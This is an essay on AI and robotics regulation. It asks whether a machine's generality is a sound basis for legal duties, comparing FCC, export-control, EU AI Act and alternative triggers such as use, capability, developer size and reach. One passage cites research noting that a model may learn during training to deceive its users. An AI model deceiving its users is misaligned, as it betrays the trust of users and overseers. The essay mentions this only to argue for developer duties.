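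Suppose the warehouse robot is worth $100,000 and contains $30,000 of American parts, including a $9,000 processor that needs a licence for the customer's country. Only the processor counts, so the share is 9% and the integrator does not need an American licence under this rule. If the robot were going to North Korea, almost all of the American parts would count, so the share would be about 30%, above the 10% limit.

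Expensive products stay under the ordinary limit more easily. A less capable robot worth $30,000 would exceed it with the same $9,000 processor, because the processor would make up 30% of the robot's value.

For some parts, the American rules set no minimum share of a product's value. A robot bound for China falls under those rules if it contains a joint that counts as specially designed for an army vehicle, however little the joint cost. An identical joint developed for general use would usually be left out of the calculation. Whether a German company needs permission to sell a robot can therefore depend on how an American engineer documented a part years ago.

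Software sold with the robot can count too, but the model that controls the robot would probably add little. The American export control on the weights of advanced models is no longer in force, and the regulations generally do not cover published weights. Separate rules can apply to foreign products with no American parts if certain American technology or equipment was used to make them.

If controlled American parts made up 40% of the robot's value, the United States could restrict its export from Germany to other countries. But the FCC would still treat the robot as foreign-produced because the integrator assembles it in Germany.

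### Transmitters and logic-bearing components

If the integrator moves assembly to Ohio and buys enough American parts to escape the FCC's ban on new foreign-produced robots, a single component could still prevent the robot from getting authorisation.

In October 2025 the FCC began to treat a product as covered if it contains a modular transmitter made by a company named on the Covered List, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. A modular transmitter is a ready-made radio unit, such as a Wi-Fi module, that manufacturers can put into many products. The warehouse robot would be barred if its Wi-Fi module came from a named company, even if every other part was American.

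A second rule, which took effect on 13 October 2026, covers "logic-bearing components", a term that evidently includes processors and similar chips. It bars a device containing such a component made by a named company if that company could not get authorisation for the finished device itself. For example, it bars telecommunications equipment with a Huawei chip. Within about a week the FCC had used the rule to stop the sale of two products containing chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary.

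The second rule is harder to apply to a robot. No company, including Huawei, could get authorisation for a new robot made in China. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) explains that the robot entry depends on the place of production, so it does not by itself trigger FCC rules aimed at named companies. A HiSilicon chip would therefore probably not disqualify a machine that counts only as a robot. It might disqualify one with cameras and a network connection if the FCC decided that the machine was also video surveillance or telecommunications equipment.

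The integrator also has to find out who made its chips. Wiley points out that there is no central list of all the companies whose components trigger the ban. A circuit board inside the gripper may contain a processor that the gripper maker bought through a distributor, so an integrator that knows its direct suppliers well may still miss a prohibited chip.

### Hardware changes to an authorised robot

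Robots that the FCC authorised before July 2026 can stay on sale, but its rules restrict later changes to them. Manufacturers can normally make minor modifications, known as permissive changes, to an authorised device without a new authorisation. Once a type of device is on the Covered List, the rules prohibit many of these changes. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) made an exception for protective software updates, but hardware changes still needed separate permission.

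This is awkward for a product built from other companies' parts. If the supplier of a motor controller goes out of business, the integrator may need a replacement with slightly different electronics. The rule can delay safety improvements, such as a controller that stops the arm faster, as well as risky changes.

In October 2026 the FCC granted its first waiver for hardware modifications to an already authorised robot. Wiley takes this as a sign that the agency will keep considering such requests while it works on permanent rules. The FCC's *In the Matter of Sercomm Corporation* (2026) granted a similar waiver in June, allowing two types of necessary hardware change to covered routers.

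Case-by-case waivers let officials check that a manufacturer isn't gradually turning an old authorised robot into a new foreign one. But they are slow for routine design fixes, and a small integrator may not have a lawyer who can apply for one. EU machinery law is a better starting point because its test is whether a change creates a danger that needs further protection. The FCC could similarly allow replacement parts that add no new radio, sensor or network function.

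### Many narrow modules

In the warehouse robot example so far, the integrator put a general model to one use. A company can also do the opposite and combine narrow parts into a machine that can do many things.

Suppose a second robot has no general-purpose model. It has six modules, one each for reading labels, planning routes, gripping boxes, weighing objects, opening doors and transcribing spoken order numbers. An ordinary program decides which module to use next. If a job has up to four steps and modules can repeat, there are 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296, or 1,554, possible sequences. Most would be pointless, but if 2% are useful, the robot can do about 31 jobs. A seventh module would raise the number of sequences to 2,800 and, at the same 2%, the number of useful jobs to 56.

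None of the modules is a general-purpose AI model, so the AI Act's rules for those models do not apply. The robot is not a general-purpose AI system either, just as a voice assistant assembled from single-task models is not. Yet nobody trained any single module to fetch a package, check its weight and take it to another room.

Laws based on the finished product are easier to apply to this robot. Section 163 of the House's defence bill could cover the robot if its maker designed it for general-purpose interaction, because the definition does not depend on how the software works. The FCC's robot entry would apply whether the robot had one job or 31. EU machinery law requires the manufacturer to assess the dangers of every job it intends the robot to do.

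Office software raises the same question. A company could connect a program that reads job applications to one that searches the web and another that writes emails. Together they could reject candidates, although none of them makes a hiring decision by itself. According to Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines extend high-risk classification to interconnected and agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. This prevents a company from avoiding the rules by dividing one system into several that appear harmless on their own.

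There is still good reason to treat the modular robot differently from one with a general model, because its manufacturer can list all 1,554 sequences and test them in a simulator, but could never list every instruction a customer might give a language model. The modular robot also can't do a job that needs a seventh skill until someone adds that skill. Its range of tasks is wide but known, so it is closer to a machine with many intended purposes than to a general-purpose AI model.

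This advantage shrinks if customers can add modules after buying the robot. Each new module may be narrow and harmless alone, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and the manufacturer may not have tested them. The manufacturer could require approval before a new module can move the arms. It would have less control over an open platform, where the installer may be the only person who knows which modules the robot has.

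### Regulating the product or the component

Some dangers exist only in the finished product. For example, a route-planning module may keep a robot's base a metre from people, while the gripping module correctly holds a long box by its middle. When the robot turns, the end of the box hits someone. Both modules could pass their own tests, because neither supplier needed to consider the other's part. Only the integrator knows the robot's speed, the size of the boxes and where people will stand.

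Regulating the finished product also gives injured workers and inspectors one company to approach first. It works for both general-purpose and narrow components, so nobody has to settle whether a robot's control model is general-purpose before judging whether the robot is safe.

But an integrator may be unable to find or fix a fault in a part it bought. Suppose 150 integrators use the same control model, which sometimes ignores the word "stop" when two people speak at once. If a thorough test costs €100,000, they would spend €15 million in total looking for the same fault. The control-model company could test for it once. It is also best placed to correct the weights, and it can see a pattern in complaints that would look like isolated accidents to each integrator.

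Rules on components also have limits. The control-model company cannot test its model with every gripper in every building, and if it were liable for every combination, it might forbid most uses. Under the FCC's rule on chips, even a ban on a component depends partly on the finished device.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the actors into foundation-model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and assigns duties using principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. Control is the clearest guide for the warehouse robot. The integrator can limit the robot's speed and add sensors, so it should be responsible for the finished machine. The control-model company can retrain its model, so it should disclose test results, warn customers about faults and fix them.

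Foreseeability supports much the same division, although both companies can foresee that a robot might hit someone. Benefit is a less helpful criterion, because the company that earns the most from a robot may be unable to make it safer.

The main weakness of the EU's current arrangement is therefore that the control-model company has a great deal of control but few legal duties to the integrator. The integrator can ask for test results and corrections in its contract, but a small integrator may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms.

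## Whether generality is a sound basis for obligations

The company that made the warehouse robot's control model has few legal duties to the integrator. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether generality is a good reason to give a maker duties at all. The case for it has four premises:

1. The duty to reduce a risk should fall on whoever can do so most cheaply.
2. If a machine has no fixed use, that is often its maker.
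3. People can recognise a general-purpose machine before it harms anyone.
4. The more general a machine is, the more harm it can do.

Together, these premises support early duties for makers of general-purpose machines, and heavier duties for makers of more general ones. If generality predicts harm poorly, the other premises can still justify light duties, but not increasing those duties with generality.

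### Who can reduce a risk most cheaply

Economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the "least-cost avoider". According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the appeal of making this party liable is that it discourages violations of people's rights without discouraging useful activity more than necessary.

Several parties can often reduce the same risk, so a law that gives duties only to the one who can do so most cheaply may leave other worthwhile precautions undone. Suppose a household robot causes an average of €400 of damage a year in each home. Its maker can halve the damage by spending €20 a year per robot on better training data, and the owner can halve what remains by spending €50 a year on keeping the floor clear. The maker's precaution is cheaper and saves €200, but the owner's €50 would save another €100.

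A duty on one party can also make the others careless. Fast Company Middle East compares AI rules with a food-safety law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of large suppliers. The suppliers may relax their checks because they expect the restaurants to catch any problem. An AI developer may likewise test less carefully if its customers have to test everything.

These objections justify changing the premise but not abandoning it. A better premise is that anyone whose precaution costs less than the harm it prevents should take it, even if someone else has a cheaper one. Obligations on the maker of a general-purpose machine would then require showing only that the maker has some worthwhile precautions available, which is easier than showing that it can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

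### Makers who cannot foresee the use

A maker may not know how its customers will use a general-purpose machine. Cato gives the example of a brokerage that uses a general AI model. The brokerage knows securities law and has a compliance team, so it is much better placed than the model's developer to avoid breaking that law.

Companies that buy AI see the same problem. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil-society groups. The forklift maker Jungheinrich described a chicken-and-egg problem in which a provider cannot give its customers all the information they need "because they don't know what I will use it for".

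However, a maker that cannot foresee particular uses can still foresee faults that would matter in most of them. Teichmann writes that the provider of a large language model can expect it to produce disinformation or toxic content, and people to try to write malware with it. The maker of a household robot doesn't know which homes have a glass table, but it can test whether the robot grips too hard when sunlight shines into its cameras.

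Some faults are also almost impossible for users to find. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a model may develop a tendency to deceive people during training, and that users may be the ones deceived. It would make little sense to leave users to deal with that. *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023) makes a similar argument about bias and privacy violations. If nobody has a duty until someone uses the model for a high-risk purpose, these faults will already have spread to many applications.

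The premise holds for faults that recur across many uses, but not for dangers that come from a particular setting. Developers and the companies that fine-tune their models also need information from each other. According to Hacker, Kilian and Costas, companies often fine-tune models without the technical details they need, while the developers distance themselves from liability for the result. A small legal-technology company told them that it had "no real insight" into how open-source models were trained.

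One proposal would extend a duty in the AI Act to providers of general-purpose *models*. The duty currently requires the first provider of an AI *system* to cooperate with a new provider. The Act already requires a written agreement for high-risk systems, but a direct duty to cooperate would help small companies that cannot negotiate good terms.

### Makers who relabel or restrict their products

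A law can use generality to prevent harm only if someone can recognise that a product is general-purpose before the harm occurs. Makers usually know that a product is versatile, because versatility is one of the main reasons people buy it. The difficulty is using that knowledge to write a legal definition that companies can't easily avoid.

Legal definitions based on generality can be loose. In a model product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, one condition for a "frontier AI model" is that it can perform tasks across at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language, reasoning, analysis and planning. A chess program arguably reasons and plans, so this condition alone would hardly distinguish it from a chatbot.

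Companies also respond to legal categories. Some that Hacker, Kilian and Costas interviewed limit or avoid high-risk AI systems, even when they lose business by doing so. A civil-society group worried that companies would instead keep such systems but describe them so that they fall outside the high-risk category. Helberger and Diakopoulos had found that the draft Act made this easy, because a provider of general-purpose AI could escape the high-risk rules by excluding every high-risk use in its instructions.

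A company should have fewer duties if it really limits its household robot to folding towels, because the robot can then no longer spill boiling water or drop a knife. Printing "towel folder" on the box without changing the robot removes neither risk, so it should not reduce the company's duties.

The hard case is a restriction that is easy to reverse. A maker might sell a robot with all but one of its skills locked, then unlock the rest with an update. A sensible rule would count a locked ability if the maker can switch it on remotely, or if an ordinary owner can unlock it without new training or hardware. Developers of downloadable models would find it harder to benefit from restrictions under this rule, because users can often remove them.

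Relabelling also reduces a company's sales, because customers who want their dishes washed too will not buy a robot advertised to the public as only folding towels. This makes generality harder to hide than training compute, which customers never see. The deterrent is weaker in sales between businesses, because a sales team can describe the robot's other abilities in private.

A machine's generality can be judged in advance, but only imprecisely. A mistake matters much less if it leads to a requirement to write a short document than if it leads to a ban.

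### Dangerous narrow systems and harmless general ones

The weakest premise is that more general machines can do more harm. The clearest counterexample is biological design tools, which are specialized but could still be misused. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The analysis found no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how easy it is to obtain, so developers do not seem to guard the more dangerous tools more closely.

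A test of generality could miss specialized biological AI tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes narrow tools built specifically to design toxins. Other biological models can work on whole genomes. Researchers have used one to generate a virus that infects bacteria, not humans, and some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. Tools of this kind also help scientists develop medicines.

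A defender of the premise can reply that general models make narrow tools more dangerous. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper, cites research suggesting that language models lower the barriers to biological misuse, while design tools raise the ceiling of possible harm. A simple formula shows how the two effects combine:

expected harm = people able to misuse a tool × share who do × average damage

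A language model mainly increases the number of people who could cause harm, while a chemical or biological design tool mainly increases the damage they could do. Developers are already adding chat interfaces to such tools, which lets inexperienced users operate them. But according to the International AI Safety Report, there is little research on how much easier this makes the tools to use, and the effect on overall risk is unclear. It is plausible that general-purpose models add risk by making specialized tools more accessible, but this doesn't establish generality as a sound basis for obligations, because it also implies that the narrow tool can be the more dangerous of the two.

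The premise also fails in the other direction. A small language model may write, translate, summarise and code, all at a mediocre level. It is more general than any protein model, but it probably can't give a competent attacker any help that a search engine can't.

Small models can still cause harm. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives the examples of image models far from the frontier that people use to create fake nude pictures, and of ageing AI in banks that keeps failing. Generality doesn't cause either problem. A program that could only create fake nudes would harm its victims just as much.

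Generality is a better guide to the variety of possible harms than to their severity. A household robot can burn, cut or trip someone, or flood the kitchen, while a welding arm has fewer ways to hurt people but might cause a worse injury. The household robot's maker has more kinds of danger to investigate and warn about. That is a good reason to require more information from the maker, but it doesn't show that the robot needs stricter safety limits than the arm.

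### Four alternatives on the same cases

Legislators could base duties on how people use a machine, its measured dangerous capabilities, the size or conduct of its developer, or the number of people it reaches. The table compares these options using some of the earlier test machines, along with a university's small language model and a small laboratory's protein-design tool that can design harmful sequences.

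The table sets the threshold for size at $1 billion in annual research spending and the threshold for reach at 45 million monthly users in the EU. It assumes that start-ups make both robots and have sold a few thousand. The transcription model comes from a medium-sized company and has 50 million monthly users in the EU. The developer of the large language model spends $3 billion a year on general AI research.

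| Case | Generality | Use | Dangerous capability | Developer's size | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed household robot | Yes | Yes, for chores that could injure someone | Depends on its strength and speed | No | No |
| Pallet-moving humanoid | Depends on whether its body or its software counts | Yes, for work near people | Depends on its strength and speed | No | No |
| Large transcription model | No | Only in sensitive settings | No | No | Yes |
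| Downloadable large language model | Yes | Only for high-risk uses | Depends on test results | Yes | Yes, if anyone can count its users |
| Small language model | Yes | Only for high-risk uses | Probably not | No | No |
| Protein-design tool | No | Depends on who uses it and why | Yes | No | No |

Duties would apply to the two factory arms and the robot vacuum mainly because of how they are used. Only a test of dangerous capability reliably covers the protein-design tool, and only a test of reach covers the transcription model in every setting.

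### Duties based on use

Product-safety laws traditionally base duties on how a product is used, which has the advantage of dealing with harm where it happens. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, considers it broadly feasible to regulate how people apply AI within a country, but is much more doubtful about regulating the development of frontier models, partly because compliance is hard to verify worldwide.

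However, duties based on use can apply very widely. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to services or opportunities, such as a job. The bill defined decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, where an algorithm determines who sees it.

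A narrower list of uses would avoid this result, but legislators would have to write it before they knew what people would do with the technology. Obligations based on use also take effect too late to prevent faults that arise in training. They work best for dangers that depend on the setting, such as those from a humanoid robot moving pallets next to workers.

### Measured dangerous capability

If the concern is that a model could help someone build a weapon, the most direct approach is to test whether it can. A rule based on such a test would cover a dangerous protein tool and exempt a harmless chatbot. The White House's classified test of hacking ability is an example of this approach.

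It is hard to decide what counts as dangerous. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a 2026 paper, compares the thresholds developers set for themselves. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that its GPT-5 model reached this level, but treated it as if it had, as a precaution.

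Anthropic has a threshold for help with *novel* chemical and biological weapons. It acknowledged that its Opus 4.7 model and many others already give significant help if part of the threshold's wording is taken "at face value". It doesn't appear to apply the wording literally, and its policy doesn't specify in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed the threshold. A legislator who copied either company's wording would have trouble enforcing it.

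*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates expected harm instead, multiplying the probability of each outcome of an attack by the harm it would cause and adding the results. If an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people and a 1 in a million chance of killing a million, the expected deaths are 0.1 + 1, or 1.1, and the less likely outcome accounts for over 90% of the total. Expected harm is a better measure of what legislators care about than a vague threshold, but the result depends heavily on a tiny probability that nobody can measure well.

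Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers may stop looking for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings new duties. This is a serious objection to a law that relies on voluntary tests. A law could instead require every developer in a broader group to run tests, but it would need another way to define that group. Measured capability therefore works better as a second stage than as the only trigger for duties.

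### The developer's size and conduct

In a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating the developer as a whole. The rules would cover any company that spent more than a set amount, for illustration $1 billion, on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten American companies were developing frontier systems.

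Some writers compare AI developers with banks, which officials often regulate as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A rule for AI companies could cover the theft of research secrets, sabotage by employees and the use of unreleased models, none of which depends on the features of a particular model.

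It could also address risks that arise from several models used together. A developer might remove dangerous biological data from its most capable agent but keep a weaker model that still has the data. The two models could be dangerous together even if neither may be very dangerous alone.

Officials also wouldn't have to decide when a fine-tuned model counts as new. A company would report regularly on important new capabilities in any of its models, and report separately if it made a major decision that greatly increased the risk. This would avoid much of the trouble with the EU's one-third rule, at least for the largest developers.

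A company could try to avoid the threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Three sister companies that each spent $400 million would fall below it, even though the group spent $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law can already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers.

The small laboratory with the protein-design tool is a harder problem, because it might never spend a hundredth of the threshold. They concede they have no very good answer for serious risks from systems behind the frontier.

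Their proposal also depends on a test of generality, which it mostly moves from the finished model to the developer's research aims. The $1 billion must go towards models meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" and solve problems across multiple domains. A company that spent $2 billion on self-driving cars would probably not be covered. It is less clear whether a company that spent as much on household robots would be, because chores such as folding laundry may not count as intellectual tasks.

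Negligence law has no spending threshold for developers. After an injury, a court asks whether the developer took reasonable care. In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of applying negligence law to developers of foundation models. A plaintiff can sue the developer of a protein model without first classifying the model as general or narrow. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, so it is a poor substitute for preventing an epidemic.

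### The number of people reached

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce risks that include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and children. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh argue that this law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, because it doesn't limit the concept to the most advanced products.

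Under the AI Act, a model can lose its systemic-risk status when better models appear, even if just as many people use it and its risks are the same. A test based on how many people a system affects avoids this problem. It also suits errors that are small individually but affect many people. A hiring program that wrongly rejects 1% of applicants harms ten people when it screens 1,000 applicants and 100,000 when it screens ten million.

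The number of people who use a model is a poor basis for rules meant to prevent rare disasters, since a protein-design tool with only a few hundred users could be misused to cause one. The number is also impossible to measure before release, and difficult to measure afterwards if people can download the model and run it on their own computers. It would therefore be a better basis for a duty to monitor harm than for a duty to test before release.

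### How the debate has changed since 2023

In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, researchers disagreed about whether duties should fall on general-purpose models at all. Hacker, Engel and Mauer argued that regulators should focus on specific high-risk applications rather than the pre-trained model. They accepted some duties for developers, for instance under rules against discrimination, and wanted to extend parts of the Digital Services Act to large generative models.

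Helberger and Diakopoulos took a middle position. They thought the high-risk rules would either start too late for general-purpose AI or cover all of it, which could be excessive. They proposed a separate "general-risk" category with its own duties. They also wanted providers of very large models to monitor systemic risks regularly, and officials to scrutinize the contracts between providers and users. The final Act adopted something close to the first two ideas, with separate duties for general-purpose models and extra ones for those with systemic risk.

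The AI Now Institute and its allies called for broader duties in a policy brief signed by over 50 people and organisations. They argued that general-purpose AI carried serious risks and that the Act must not exempt it. According to Open Future's *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023), they wanted regulation throughout a product's life, with developers accountable for their data and design choices.

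Since the first duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, Hacker's work has focused more on improving model providers' duties than on avoiding them. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh accept that legislators may legitimately use compute, benchmarks or company size to limit the heaviest duties to certain models, but they object to treating such a limit as proof that other models pose no systemic risk. Hacker, Kilian and Costas want model providers to give more help to the companies that build on their models, but they also prefer sector-specific rules for machinery and medical devices. Legislators have since moved towards such rules for machinery.

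Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, are more critical of the Act's design. They want the AI Office to reconsider its compute thresholds, partly because smaller specialised models are improving. CERRE, which published the paper, received support or input for the project from Amazon and Microsoft, among others. The paper still supports some duties, recommending that after release every company in the chain should share the information that others need to deal with incidents.

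American supporters of duties on developers now focus on the most powerful models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, argues that frontier AI is too consequential for a hands-off approach. It reports that three states have laws requiring safety frameworks and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation. Much of the disagreement is now about which developers to cover and what to require of them.

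### Disclosure and heavier duties

Whether generality is a sound basis for obligations depends on what those obligations are. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range, from publishing information about risky activities to the kind of licences and constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. A test that is accurate enough to decide who must publish information may be much too crude to decide who must be inspected.

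Suppose 1,000 models meet a test of generality and 20 of them are dangerous. If each developer has to spend €20,000 on documentation, the total cost is €20 million. If each has to spend €2 million on intensive safety testing, the total is €2 billion, of which €1.96 billion is spent on models that aren't dangerous. But if officials could use the documentation to narrow the group to 100 models before requiring the tests, the total for both would be €220 million. This saving depends on the documentation being accurate and detailed enough for officials to keep all 20 dangerous models in the group.

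Generality is a reasonable basis for requiring documentation, because the maker of a general-purpose machine knows things that its customers need to know and can't easily find out. This is true even if the machine poses little risk, so the requirement can be justified whether or not generality predicts how severe a harm will be.

The same reasoning supports a duty to share information about accidents after release, because a model's provider can see patterns that its customers miss. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche point out that the AI Act requires monitoring and incident reporting from providers of models with systemic risk, but nothing comparable from providers of other general-purpose models.

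Heavier duties should require stronger evidence of danger. Legislators could require tests of specific capabilities for the most advanced general models and base any further restrictions on the results. They would still need to decide which developers the testing requirement covers, and could use the developer's size, the model's generality or its training compute to help decide. But generality alone should not trigger a duty to hire outside auditors or build expensive safeguards, because the university would then have to bear those costs for its small language model.

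Generality is an even weaker basis for a ban, such as the one on Pentagon purchases in section 163 of the House's defence bill. If the aim is to prevent spying, a ban should depend on a robot's sensors, its connections and who can access its data, not on how many tasks it can do.

Obligations for narrow but dangerous tools need a trigger other than generality. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a 2025 paper on British AI policy, describes several options for biological design tools. A government could identify the riskiest tools, require assessments and safeguards for them, and give unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise. It could also begin more cautiously, by reviewing the scientific literature to assess the risks and writing voluntary guidelines with industry. A review by officials would also avoid relying on developers to look for dangers that might bring them new duties.
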